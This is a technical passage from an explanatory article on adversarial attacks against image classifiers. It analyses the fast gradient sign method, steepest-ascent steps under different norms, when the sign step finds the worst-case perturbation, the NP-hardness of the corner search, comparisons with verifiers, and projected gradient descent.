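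The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector equals 1 when all slopes have the same absolute value, and falls as the gradient becomes more concentrated in a few entries. If the slopes are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, their average absolute value is √(2/π) times their root-mean-square value. With thousands of entries, the cosine is very close to 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of about 37°.

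When one slope dominates, the cosine of the angle between the sign step and the gradient approaches 1/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image that is 0.018, so the two are almost at right angles. A corner chosen at random typically has a cosine of about the same size, positive or negative. The sign step is still the best corner of the box. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker loses anything useful by stepping at this angle to the gradient.

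Mehouachi and Jabari connect the cosine to a participation ratio, (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², adapted from a physics measure of how widely an electron is spread out. The ratio estimates how many of the gradient's d entries contribute meaningfully, and it lies between 1 and d. Dividing it by d and taking the square root gives the cosine. The ratio is about 2 out of 3 in the example and about 1,956 out of 3,072 for a Gaussian gradient for CIFAR-10. They also prove that the angle between the L2 and Lp steps never shrinks as p rises from 2. In the example, the angle is 22° at p = 4 and 36° at L-infinity.

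The sign step is also long in Euclidean terms. Every corner of the full box is ε√d from the centre. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that distance is 1.74, roughly three and a half times the usual L2 limit of 0.5. An attacker who spread that L2 limit evenly over all the entries could change each by only 2.3/255, instead of 8/255. The distance grows with the size of the picture, and at the same ε it is about 12 for a picture with 150,000 entries, which is typical for the ImageNet dataset.

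### Where the pixel range changes the L1 answer

Under an L-infinity limit, clipping the sign step to valid pixel values loses nothing. Under an L1 limit, Croce and Hein show that an attacker must account for the pixel range when choosing the step. With the usual limit of 12, the unrestricted steepest step would move one entry by 12, but an entry can move by at most 1 within the valid range. Clipping that step would leave at least eleven-twelfths of the allowed change unused.

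The best valid step instead moves the entry with the largest absolute slope as far as its pixel range allows, then the entry with the next largest, and so on until the budget is used up. (The printed proposition sorts the slopes in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.) Take x = (0.95, 0.5, 0.02) with g = (3, −1, 0.5) and an L1 budget of 0.1. The first entry can rise by only 0.05, which gains 0.15. Using the remaining 0.05 to lower the second entry gains another 0.05, for a total of 0.20. Clipping the single-coordinate step would gain only 0.15.

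The pixel range therefore makes the steepest L1 step less sparse. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an entry can move by 0.5 on average in the direction of ascent, so it takes about 24 entries to use up a budget of 12. Croce and Hein calculate that the expected number is somewhat higher for realistic budgets.

Changing 24 of 3,072 entries at a time is still too slow for an attack with few iterations. Croce and Hein's attack starts by changing a fifth of the entries and changes fewer as it goes, so its early steps depart from the steepest step by design.

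An attack with several steps must also return to the allowed set after each one. Earlier L1 attacks moved the picture to the nearest point of the L1 ball and then clipped it to the pixel range, which left part of the budget unused and some allowed pictures out of reach. Croce and Hein compute the nearest point that satisfies both limits, with essentially the same amount of computation. On two CIFAR-10 networks, this change raised the loss and lowered the accuracy under attack in almost every case, including when the earlier attacks used it. Ignoring the pixel range matters less for L2, where the usual limit is much smaller.

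### The same rule applied to a model's weights

The choice of norm also matters in training, where each step changes the weights to lower the loss. Davenport and Romberg (2026), in their optimization course notes, describe gradient descent as steepest relative to the Euclidean norm. An L-infinity limit gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount against its slope. A layer's weights often form a matrix, and one measure of a matrix's size is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The steepest step in that norm sets all the nonzero stretching factors of the gradient matrix to the same value and keeps their directions, much as the sign step keeps only the sign of each slope. The Muon optimizer takes approximately this step, using a running average of recent gradients.

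## How does the fast gradient sign method follow from this?

The fast gradient sign method takes a single steepest-ascent step under the L-infinity limit and uses the whole limit at once:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(g)

An attacker could instead take several shorter steps and recompute g after each. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step because they wanted to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to use them throughout training, and the earlier search by Szegedy and colleagues was too slow for that.

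### The algorithm and its cost

Given a picture x, its label y and a limit ε, the attacker does the following:

1. Run x forward through the network and compute the loss L(θ, x, y).
2. Run backpropagation from the loss back to the picture to get g.
3. Set each δᵢ to ε if gᵢ is positive, to −ε if it is negative, and to 0 if it is zero.
4. Add δ to x and clip the result to the valid pixel range.

Almost all the computation is in the forward and backward passes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) calls the method "fast" because it needs no iteration. Lyu and colleagues estimated that computing a perturbation of this kind for every training image roughly doubles training time. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter, implements the attack in four lines of Python, without the clipping.

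*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of standard attacks, omits the sign and gives the update as x plus ε times the gradient. That step would be steepest for Euclidean distance, and its length would depend on the size of the slopes. If every slope were 0.001, it would move each pixel by a thousandth of ε.

### Aiming at a chosen label

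To make the network output a particular label t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were correct and then lowers it:

x_adv = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

Here ∇ₓL(θ, x, t) is the gradient of the loss for label t with respect to the input x. The minus sign selects the corner where the linear approximation of that loss is lowest. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used either a random label for t or the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

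With two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical, because raising the probability of one label lowers the other's by the same amount. With more classes they usually differ, because the untargeted step moves away from the correct label regardless of which wrong label replaces it.

### From a linear model to a network

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method from the linear model, where moving to the best corner shifts the score w·x by εmd, where d is the number of weights and m is their average absolute value.

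If d = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and every weight has absolute value 0.1, each coordinate can shift the score by up to 0.005, so together they can shift it by up to 5. To raise the score by 5, every δᵢ must have the same sign as wᵢ, and to lower it by 5, the opposite sign. A corner chosen at random shifts the score by about 0.16 (one standard deviation), which is 0.005 times √1,000.

Logistic regression turns a score s into a probability with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 2 gives the correct class a probability of 88%. The worst corner lowers the score to −3 and the probability to 5%, while a typical random corner leaves the probability between 86% and 90%. To lower the score to zero, where the label changes, the attacker has to choose 700 of the 1,000 signs correctly. Random choices get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of 16, so a random corner would have to be more than 12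 standard deviations above the mean to change the label.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to accidental steganography, a message hidden in a picture by chance. The model responds to a faint pattern that lines up with its weights, even when other patterns are much stronger.

A shift of 5 is large only if the scores of unaltered pictures are small. If those scores also grow in proportion to d, adding dimensions does not make the model easier to fool.

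For a network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced w with the input gradient, relying on the linear approximation.

### Logistic regression, where the method is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method finds the true worst case at any ε. Let y be 1 or −1, and let the model give the label 1 a probability of σ(w·x + b), where b is a constant. The cross-entropy loss is then:

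L = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

The quantity y(w·x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the label is right. The input gradient is −y·σ(−y(w·x + b))·w. Because σ is always positive, the sign of this gradient is −y·sign(w), and the method's perturbation is δ = −εy·sign(w). Since y² = 1 and w·sign(w) = ‖w‖₁, adding δ lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. By the corner proof, no perturbation in the box can lower it further. The loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the worst-case loss is:

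log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

The linear approximation gives the right corner even though the loss is curved, because the loss depends on the picture only through a linear score. But the approximation gets the size of the increase wrong. In the example with a margin of 2 and ε‖w‖₁ = 5, it predicts a rise in loss from 0.13 to 0.72, while the loss actually rises to 3.05.

In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) extend the formula to any norm by replacing ‖w‖₁ with the dual norm of w. They point out that the more elaborate attacks developed for deep networks are no stronger against linear models, because a single step already solves the inner maximization.

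The result does not hold for linear classifiers with three or more classes. The corner that most raises the score of a wrong class k relative to the correct class y is ε·sign(w_k − w_y), where w_k and w_y are the two classes' weights. This corner can differ between wrong classes. The gradient is a sum of the differences w_k − w_y, weighted by the probabilities the model gives the wrong classes, so its signs may not match the worst corner.

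### A misplaced label in the original formula

Goodfellow and colleagues print the worst-case loss as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + exp(z)). In this formula y multiplies ε‖w‖₁ as well as the score w·x + b, which is correct when y = 1 but gives the term the wrong sign when y = −1, so that the perturbation lowers the loss. For a picture with y = −1, a score of −2 and ε‖w‖₁ = 5, the true worst-case loss is 3.05, but the printed formula gives 0.001, which is less than the loss on the unaltered picture.

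The error comes from writing the sign of the gradient as −sign(w), which omits the label. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) noticed the omission and corrected the formula in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. Feng and Paudice (2026) also give the correct form in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*.

The original attack experiment probably used the right signs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. If they had left out the label when computing the perturbations, one digit would have become easier to classify, and the error rate could not have been much above 50%.

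### How this differs from L1 weight decay

L1 weight decay is a standard way to keep a model's weights small. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + λ‖w‖₁

Training a linear model on worst-case perturbations also penalizes ‖w‖₁, but the penalty is inside the exponential of the logistic loss. Weight decay pushes the norm down with constant strength λ. Under adversarial training, the strength is ε·σ(−r), where r = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁ is the margin that remains after the attack. This strength is nearly ε when r is −5, half of ε when r is 0, and less than a hundredth of ε when r is 5. An image that the model still classifies correctly by a large margin after the attack therefore contributes almost nothing to the penalty.

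Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since weight decay continues to shrink the weights even when the margins are already large. In their experiments on MNIST digits with maxout networks (whose units output the largest of several linear functions), adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. With weight decay on the first layer at a coefficient of 0.0025, the network's error on the training set stayed above 5%. Galloway and colleagues object that this is a single trial with few details reported.

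They also dispute that the penalty disappears on its own. When they trained logistic regression on 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, most pictures had small or negative margins for much of training, so the penalty stayed near full strength and drove most of the weights towards zero. The final model correctly classified about 96% of unaltered test pictures and 71% of attacked ones, but an attacker could reduce its accuracy to chance by setting a few chosen pixels to white.

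Whether the penalty fades depends on the data. Multiplying w and b by a constant multiplies every r by the same constant. If some linear classifier has a positive r on every training picture, scaling its weights up drives the worst-case loss towards zero, even though ‖w‖₁ grows without limit. If every classifier has a negative r on some picture, scaling up increases the loss on that picture. Feng and Paudice assume the first case and prove that gradient descent with any constant step size reduces the worst-case loss roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps, with constants that depend on the data. For any given number of steps, they also construct a dataset on which the loss is still well above zero. Galloway and colleagues' model had a negative r on 29% of test pictures, so probably no linear classifier has a positive r on all their training pictures.

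### The first results and the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these error rates in 2014, on models trained without any defence:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

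The CIFAR-10 limit of 0.1 is not comparable with today's 8/255 because the images had been preprocessed to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 was a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the pixel range. The paper's best-known example is an ImageNet photograph that GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a step with ε = 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

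Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack as evidence for what became known as the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which holds that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity and overfitting. As further evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that when they increased ε along the attack direction for one digit, the network's logits changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. Averaging twelve maxout networks gave little protection, with an error rate of 91.1%. They also tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular stored points and is far from linear. It misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2% in its mistakes.

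The fast gradient sign method only needs the network to be approximately linear between a picture and its attacked version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* claims that the many linear regions between the two falsify the linearity explanation, but those regions rule out only exact linearity.

Galloway and colleagues also object that linear models are not always so easy to fool. They trained another logistic regression model on 3s and 7s, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and penalizing the Euclidean length of the weights. At ε = 0.25, its error rate under attack was 59% instead of 99%, but its error rate on unaltered digits was 4% instead of 1.6%. Linearity explains how many small changes add up to a large one, but it does not by itself explain the difference under attack, because both models are linear. The damage also depends on the weights,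 since an attack succeeds when ε‖w‖₁ exceeds the margin, and training can change the ratio between the two.

### Built for speed

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel with a nonzero slope by the full ε, even when a smaller step would be enough. In the 1,000-coordinate example, the margin is 2 and ‖w‖₁ is 100, so a step of 0.02 per coordinate reaches the decision boundary. With ε = 0.05, the method moves each coordinate 2.5 times as far.

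Szegedy and colleagues search for the closest adversarial example with an optimizer called L-BFGS. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the attacker minimizes a weighted sum of the squared distance and the loss for the target label, then repeats the optimization with different weights to find the smallest distance that works. They stress that the fast gradient sign method was never meant to find minimal perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues report that it also generally succeeds less often than L-BFGS, and they give an error rate of only 63% to 69% on ImageNet pictures for limits between 2 and 32 steps out of 255.

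The method also moves pixels that hardly matter, such as those near the border of a digit, by the full ε. This increases the Euclidean size of the perturbation but not its L-infinity size. Galloway and colleagues scaled the gradient to length 1, multiplied it by 100 and clipped each entry to ±ε, so that pixels with very small slopes moved by less than ε. On one of their models, this produced almost the same error rate as the fast gradient sign method (58.9% against 59.1%) with about an eighth less Euclidean distortion.

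Researchers still use the method where speed matters. Feng and Paudice describe it as a common approximation to the inner maximization in adversarial training. It is also one step of projected gradient descent with step size ε.

The fast gradient sign method is too weak to use alone as a test of robustness. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, an MNIST network trained against projected gradient descent has an error rate of 2.58% under the single step and 2.86% under forty smaller steps. Kurakin and colleagues advised in 2016 against evaluating a network with any one-step attack computed from the true label, because a network trained on images perturbed this way can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

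## Is the chosen corner the true worst case?

The corner ε·sign(g) maximizes the linear approximation of the loss over the perturbation box. Calling it the worst case for a real network assumes that the loss itself is highest at a corner and that ε·sign(g) is that corner. When the loss is curved, its highest point can be at a different corner or inside the box.

Below, f(δ) is the loss at x + δ with the weights and label held fixed, so g is the gradient of f at δ = 0.

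### How far short the step can fall

The linear approximation would be exact if the slopes were constant across the box, so its error depends on how much they change. Suppose that moving an L-infinity distance r changes the gradient by at most βr in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes in all d slopes. The loss at the corner ε·sign(g) is then within βε² of the highest loss in the box.

To prove this, travel in a straight line from the original picture to any δ in the box. After a fraction t of the journey, the gradient differs from g by at most βtε. Since no entry of δ exceeds ε, Hölder's inequality says that the loss and its linear approximation are drifting apart at a rate of at most βtε² per unit of t. Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives:

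|f(δ) − f(0) − g·δ| ≤ βε²/2

The approximation may therefore overestimate the loss at the chosen corner by up to βε²/2 and underestimate the loss at the true worst point by up to the same amount. The approximate loss is at least as high at the chosen corner as at the true worst point, so the true loss at the corner is at most βε² below the maximum.

No smaller constant works for every loss. One example is the single-coordinate loss f(δ) = sδ − βδ|δ|/2, where s is a small positive slope at δ = 0. This loss curves down to the right of zero and up to the left. The sign step moves right to δ = ε, where the loss is lower than at δ = −ε by βε² − 2sε. This gap approaches βε² as s approaches zero.

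The guarantee is useful only if βε is small compared with ‖g‖₁. If βε is a tenth of ‖g‖₁, the step achieves at least 90% of the largest possible rise in loss. If the two are equal, it achieves at least a third, and if βε is twice ‖g‖₁, there is no guarantee. Halving ε halves the predicted gain but quarters the error bound, so the guarantee improves as the box shrinks.

Three things make β large compared with the gradient:

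- **The number of entries.** For a smooth loss, β can be as large as the sum of the absolute second derivatives over all pairs of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 9.4 million such pairs, so tiny curvatures can add up just as tiny slopes do.
- **Steep logits.** Near a decision boundary, multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies the slopes of the loss by 10 and its curvature by 100.
- **Confidence.** If the network is nearly certain of the correct label, g is small at the original picture, while the slopes elsewhere in the box may be large.

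The sign step can find the exact worst case even when β is large. It does so in the logistic regression example with ‖w‖₁ = 100 and ε = 0.05, where β is ‖w‖₁²/4 = 2,500 and the bound is 6.25.

For a ReLU network, no finite β exists, because the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. But if the gradient stays within D of g in the L1 norm throughout the box, the same argument gives a cruder bound of 2εD on the shortfall.

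The chosen corner is the true worst case if no slope changes sign anywhere in the box, because moving each entry towards its chosen limit then never lowers the loss, even if the slopes change in size. Binary linear classifiers meet this condition at any ε. In a network, a single pixel with a slope close to zero can violate it, though the resulting error may be tiny.

### When the loss is convex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss always reaches its maximum over the box at some corner. We can get to such a corner from any worst point by changing one entry of δ at a time. With the other entries fixed, the loss along that entry's interval lies on or below the line joining its values at the two ends, so at one of the ends the loss is at least as high as at the current point. We move the entry to that end and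 repeat for the others, reaching a corner after at most d moves without lowering the loss.

This proof only requires the loss to be convex in each coordinate separately, so it also covers losses such as δ₁δ₂, which is linear in each coordinate but not convex as a whole.

The best corner may still be one that the sign step does not choose. Take a single coordinate with ε = 1 and

f(δ) = max(0.1δ, −2δ − 1)

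At δ = 0 the loss is 0 and its slope is 0.1, so the sign step goes to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.1. At δ = −1 the loss is 1. The steep part of the function begins at about δ = −0.48 and can't be inferred from the slope at zero. For any ε below about 0.53, the sign step would have gone to the end with the higher loss.

A convex loss never falls below its tangent, so the sign step always raises the loss by at least the predicted ε‖g‖₁, though another corner can raise it much more.

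The sign step can fail in the same way for a linear softmax classifier with three or more classes. The cross-entropy loss is convex in the picture, so some corner is worst, but the step may choose another. Suppose δ can range from −1 to 1, and the correct class has a score of 0, wrong class A has a score of δ − 2, and wrong class B has a score of −8δ − 5. At δ = 0, the classifier gives A a probability of 11.8% and B a probability of 0.6%. The slope of the loss is the sum of the two scores' slopes, weighted by these probabilities, which is 0.118 × 1 − 0.006 × 8, or about 0.07. The slope is positive, so the sign step goes to δ = 1, where the correct class still has a probability of 73%. At δ = −1, B has a probability of 95%. The step misses this corner because the gradient gives more weight to A, which is more probable at the start, even though B's score can rise eight times as fast.

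For linear classifiers, an attacker can find out whether any perturbation in the box changes the label by trying the best corner for each wrong class, ε·sign(w_k − w_y). If none of these corners changes the label, nothing in the box does. With ten classes, this takes nine tries. The cross-entropy may be higher at another corner that compromises between several wrong classes.

### When the worst point is inside the box

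If the loss can curve downwards, its highest point may not be a corner. Suppose the loss is f(δ) = δ − δ² and ε = 1. The slope at zero is 1, so the sign step goes to δ = 1, where the loss is 0, the same as at the start. The loss at the other corner, δ = −1, is −2, so an attacker who tried both corners would still gain nothing. The peak loss is 0.25 at δ = 0.5, which the sign step would reach if ε were 0.5.

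ReLU networks can behave the same way, even though they are made of linear pieces. Two units are enough:

f(δ) = ReLU(δ + 1) − 2·ReLU(δ − 0.5) − 1

Between δ = −1 and δ = 0.5, only the first unit is active and the function rises with slope 1. At 0.5 the second unit switches on and the slope becomes −1. The function is 0 at the original picture, 0.5 at the peak and 0 again at δ = 1.

The regions where a ReLU network is linear generally divide the box into smaller polytopes. Within each polytope, the cross-entropy is convex and reaches its maximum at a vertex, so at least one of these vertices is a worst point in the box. Some of the vertices are corners of the box, but others lie inside it or on its faces, where units switch on or off.

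### Why searching every corner is hard

A method faster than trying all 2^3072 corners might exist, but probably not one that works for every network. The argument uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

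A formula can be turned into a network whose inputs each run from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so that the corners of the box are the possible assignments. For the clause above, the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 at corners where the clause fails and 0 at every other corner. The network has one such unit for each clause and subtracts all their outputs from 1. Its output is therefore 1 at corners that satisfy the formula and at most 0 at the others. A fast way to find the corner with the highest output in any ReLU network would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

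Searching the whole box is easy for this network. Setting every input to 0.5 makes all the clause units output zero, so the centre of the box scores 1 whether or not the formula has a solution. Subtracting x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) for each input x makes that search hard too. This penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so only a corner can score 1.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, use a reduction from 3-SAT to prove that deciding whether a perturbation box contains an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) had already stated the result in terms of the loss. For any box, there are ReLU networks for which maximizing the loss over that box is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The paper credits this result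 essentially to Katz and colleagues, who had studied the verification of ReLU networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that even approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial example is hard, though only for the L1 norm.

Moon and colleagues also call the corner search NP-hard, reasoning that an exhaustive search takes exponentially many queries. That reason is not sufficient, because a problem with a slow exhaustive search can also have a fast solution, as the linear case does. The NP-hardness follows instead from the 3-SAT construction.

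These are worst-case results about networks designed for the proof. Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in natural settings, so trained networks may be easier to attack than the theorem suggests.

Moon and colleagues' search flips entries only while the loss rises. If each flip to +ε gained less as more entries were already at +ε, a theorem would guarantee that the search reaches at least a third of the best value. They show that this condition can fail even for logistic regression. With the loss log(1 + exp(δ₁ + δ₂)) and ε = 1, starting from (−1, −1), raising one entry to 1 increases the loss by 0.57, and then raising the other increases it by 1.43. In practice, the search still generally reached a slightly higher loss than projected gradient descent (PGD) when attacking an adversarially trained network on 100 CIFAR-10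 pictures with ε = 8/255.

### Does training make the loss convex?

Mehouachi and Jabari argue that the loss becomes convex around each image within a few epochs (passes through the training data). They split the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, into one term that can only curve the loss upwards and another that can curve it either way. The second term is weighted by the network's errors, so they expect it to shrink as training reduces those errors. As evidence, they plot the loss around several CIFAR-10 training images after one epoch and after ten, along the two directions where the Hessian's curvature is most extreme.

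The network's errors may be small at a training picture, but an attacker searches the box for points where they are large. The term that can bend the loss downwards need not be small at those points, so the argument is weakest there.

The Hessian also gives little information about a network made of linear pieces. Within each piece the cross-entropy is convex even before training, so the loss bends downward only at the switching points, where the Hessian does not exist. The two-unit example above has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its peak. Plots of the loss can show such bends, but each plot covers only two of 3,072 dimensions. With ten classes, at least 3,063 independent directions have exactly zero curvature at the original picture, so choosing the direction with the least curvature does not identify the one along which the loss is most likely to bend downward farther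 away.

If the loss were convex across the whole box, some corner would be the worst point, and an attacker could ignore the interior. Mehouachi and Jabari claim only that the worst point is on the boundary, which is a weaker claim because most of a box's boundary is faces rather than corners.

Even if the loss were convex, ε·sign(g) could be the wrong corner, as the example with max(0.1δ, −2δ − 1) shows, and the right corner could be hard to find. Suppose some pairs of coordinates are linked, and the loss is the sum of (δᵢ − δⱼ)² over the linked pairs, which is convex. With ε = 1, a linked pair adds 4 if its entries have opposite signs and 0 if they have the same sign. The corner with the highest loss therefore splits the coordinates into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. The gradient at the centre of the box is zero,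 so it doesn't indicate which corner to choose.

Mehouachi and Jabari also give a formula for the worst perturbation that uses the gradient at the worst point instead of at the original picture. For the box, this is δ = ε·sign(∇f(δ)), so each entry of δ at the worst corner must have the same sign as the slope for that entry. More than one corner can meet this condition. In the example with max(0.1δ, −2δ − 1), both ends meet it, because the slope is 0.1 at δ = 1 and −2 at δ = −1.

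For a Euclidean limit, they prove that if 2ε times the largest curvature is less than the length of g, only one perturbation meets the corresponding condition. Their extension to other norms assumes that every slope stays away from zero, which is hard to guarantee for thousands of pixels. Their training method does not depend on the convexity claim because, as they note, a single step is the same whether the loss is linear or merely convex.

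### Comparing attacks with exact answers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation in the box changes the label, usually by showing that the margin (the correct class's logit minus a wrong class's logit) stays positive. An attack searches for the point in the box where the margin is lowest. The true minimum lies between the verifier's lower bound and the lowest margin the attack finds, so if the two are equal, both are exact.

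One exact method, mixed-integer programming, gives a yes-or-no variable to every ReLU that could be on at some points in the box and off at others. Another, branch and bound, first bounds the output of each of these units between straight lines, which gives a quick but loose bound for the whole network. If that bound is too loose to give an answer, the verifier splits one unit into an "on" case and an "off" case, bounds each separately, and keeps splitting as needed. The number of cases can double with every split.

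In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) compared the margins PGD found with near-exact minima for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. PGD's margins were too high by an average of 0.17 at a limit of 0.01 and 0.20 at a limit of 0.03. Their own method, which solves an exact description of the network with a local optimizer, was off by 0.0005 and 0.003. They attribute PGD's gap to poor local optima.

The comparison probably understates what an attacker can do. The PGD runs took an average of 0.002 seconds, whereas many of the mixed-integer runs reached a time limit of 2,500 seconds. The comparison also treats PGD as giving no valid bound when it finds no adversarial example, although the margin at any point in the box is an upper bound on the minimum margin. Still, the results show that a quick multi-step attack can miss the worst case by a measurable amount, and a single sign step would usually do no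 better.

More thorough attacks come closer to the true worst case. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks small enough for exact methods, and compared the nearest adversarial example that any attack found with the exact nearest one. On average, the attacks overestimated the distance by between 2.04% and 4.65%. The result may not carry over to large networks.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far one of the strongest verifiers, α,β-CROWN, gets on whole test sets. It had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The last column below adds the undecided pictures to those proven robust, which gives the range for the true robust accuracy:

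| Limit | Network | Proven robust | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |

At 8/255, the verifier can determine for almost every picture whether any allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. But these networks were trained specifically to be easier to verify, and the two tested at that limit classify only about 57% of unaltered pictures correctly. For most other networks of useful size, the exact worst case remains unknown.

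Even when a network can't be solved exactly for every picture, a verifier's results can come close to an attack's. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that, on most of its benchmarks, its verifier combined with branch and bound proves robustness for nearly as many pictures as survive PGD. On those benchmarks, PGD must have found an adversarial example for nearly every picture that has one. The limits are Euclidean, so the result does not directly concern corners of the box.

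Such agreement is not guaranteed. The 2026 competition included SoundnessBench, a set of artificial problems with counterexamples that its designers hid from PGD. The competition also included 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, half with a solution and half without, so the organizers would know the right answers. Both sets test whether a verifier wrongly declares a network safe when an ordinary attack would find no counterexample.

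Most practical verifiers also run attacks, since a single adversarial example is enough to disprove robustness. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) starts with ten steps of PGD and then, during branch and bound, repeatedly runs a 500-step version of the fast gradient sign method with momentum. The verifier is exact in principle, but it sometimes returns no answer within its limit of 60 or 300 seconds per question.

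Rounding matters when an attack returns a corner, because each entry is exactly at its limit and a small numerical error can push it outside the box. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the limits by no more than a small tolerance. A verifier could therefore correctly prove that a box was safe while another program received credit for an adversarial example just outside it. Since 2026, the organizers have checked every input against the original limits with no tolerance.

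## Do stronger attacks also end at corners?

The fast gradient sign method takes one step and ends at a corner when no slope is zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. An entry of the perturbation can therefore reverse direction before it reaches its limit, so the attack can end inside the box or on one of its faces.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

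The attacker chooses a step size α smaller than ε and a starting point, which is either the original picture or a random point in the box. The attacker then repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current picture, x + δ.
2. Add α·sign(g) to δ.
3. Clip each entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.

The third operation is the projection. It moves the picture to the nearest point of the box.

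Take a picture with two entries and ε = 0.1, and suppose a perturbation raises the loss by 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 10δ₂². Increasing the first entry always helps, while increasing the second helps only up to 0.05. The two slopes are 2 and 1 − 20δ₂. Starting from the original picture with α = 0.04, PGD does the following:

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Slopes at this point | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 1 | 0 |
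| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2 and 0.2 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2 and −0.6 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2 and 0.2 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2 and −0.6 | 0.216 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2 and 0.2 | 0.224 |

From the third step on, the first entry stays at its limit because clipping undoes every further push. The second entry alternates between 0.04 and 0.08, on either side of 0.05, where the loss peaks. The fast gradient sign method would go straight to the corner (0.1, 0.1), where the loss rises by only 0.200. The largest rise in the box is 0.225, at (0.1, 0.05), which lies on an edge.

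The loss falls between steps 3 and 4, so an attacker should keep the best point found rather than the last one. A smaller step size narrows the oscillation but requires more steps. An entry that starts at zero needs at least ε/α steps in the same direction to reach its limit, and one that starts at the opposite limit needs twice as many. With α = ε/6, twelve such steps are enough from any starting point.

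Each step of PGD solves a small version of the original linear problem. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) proves that the clipped step maximizes the linear approximation over the overlap between the full box and a smaller box of radius α around the current point. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so the coordinate-by-coordinate proof applies and the step ends at one of its corners. The paper's proof depends on both limits using the L-infinity norm. With Euclidean limits, stepping and then projecting can miss the best point of the overlap.

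### What has to be true at a local maximum

A local maximum is a point where no small move inside the box raises the loss. If the loss is smooth and an entry δᵢ is strictly between its limits at such a point, the slope of the loss with respect to δᵢ must be zero. Otherwise, a small change to δᵢ in one direction would raise the loss.

An entry at +ε can only move down, so its slope must be zero or positive, and an entry at −ε can only move up, so its slope must be zero or negative. Every entry with a nonzero slope is therefore at the limit in the direction that increases the loss.

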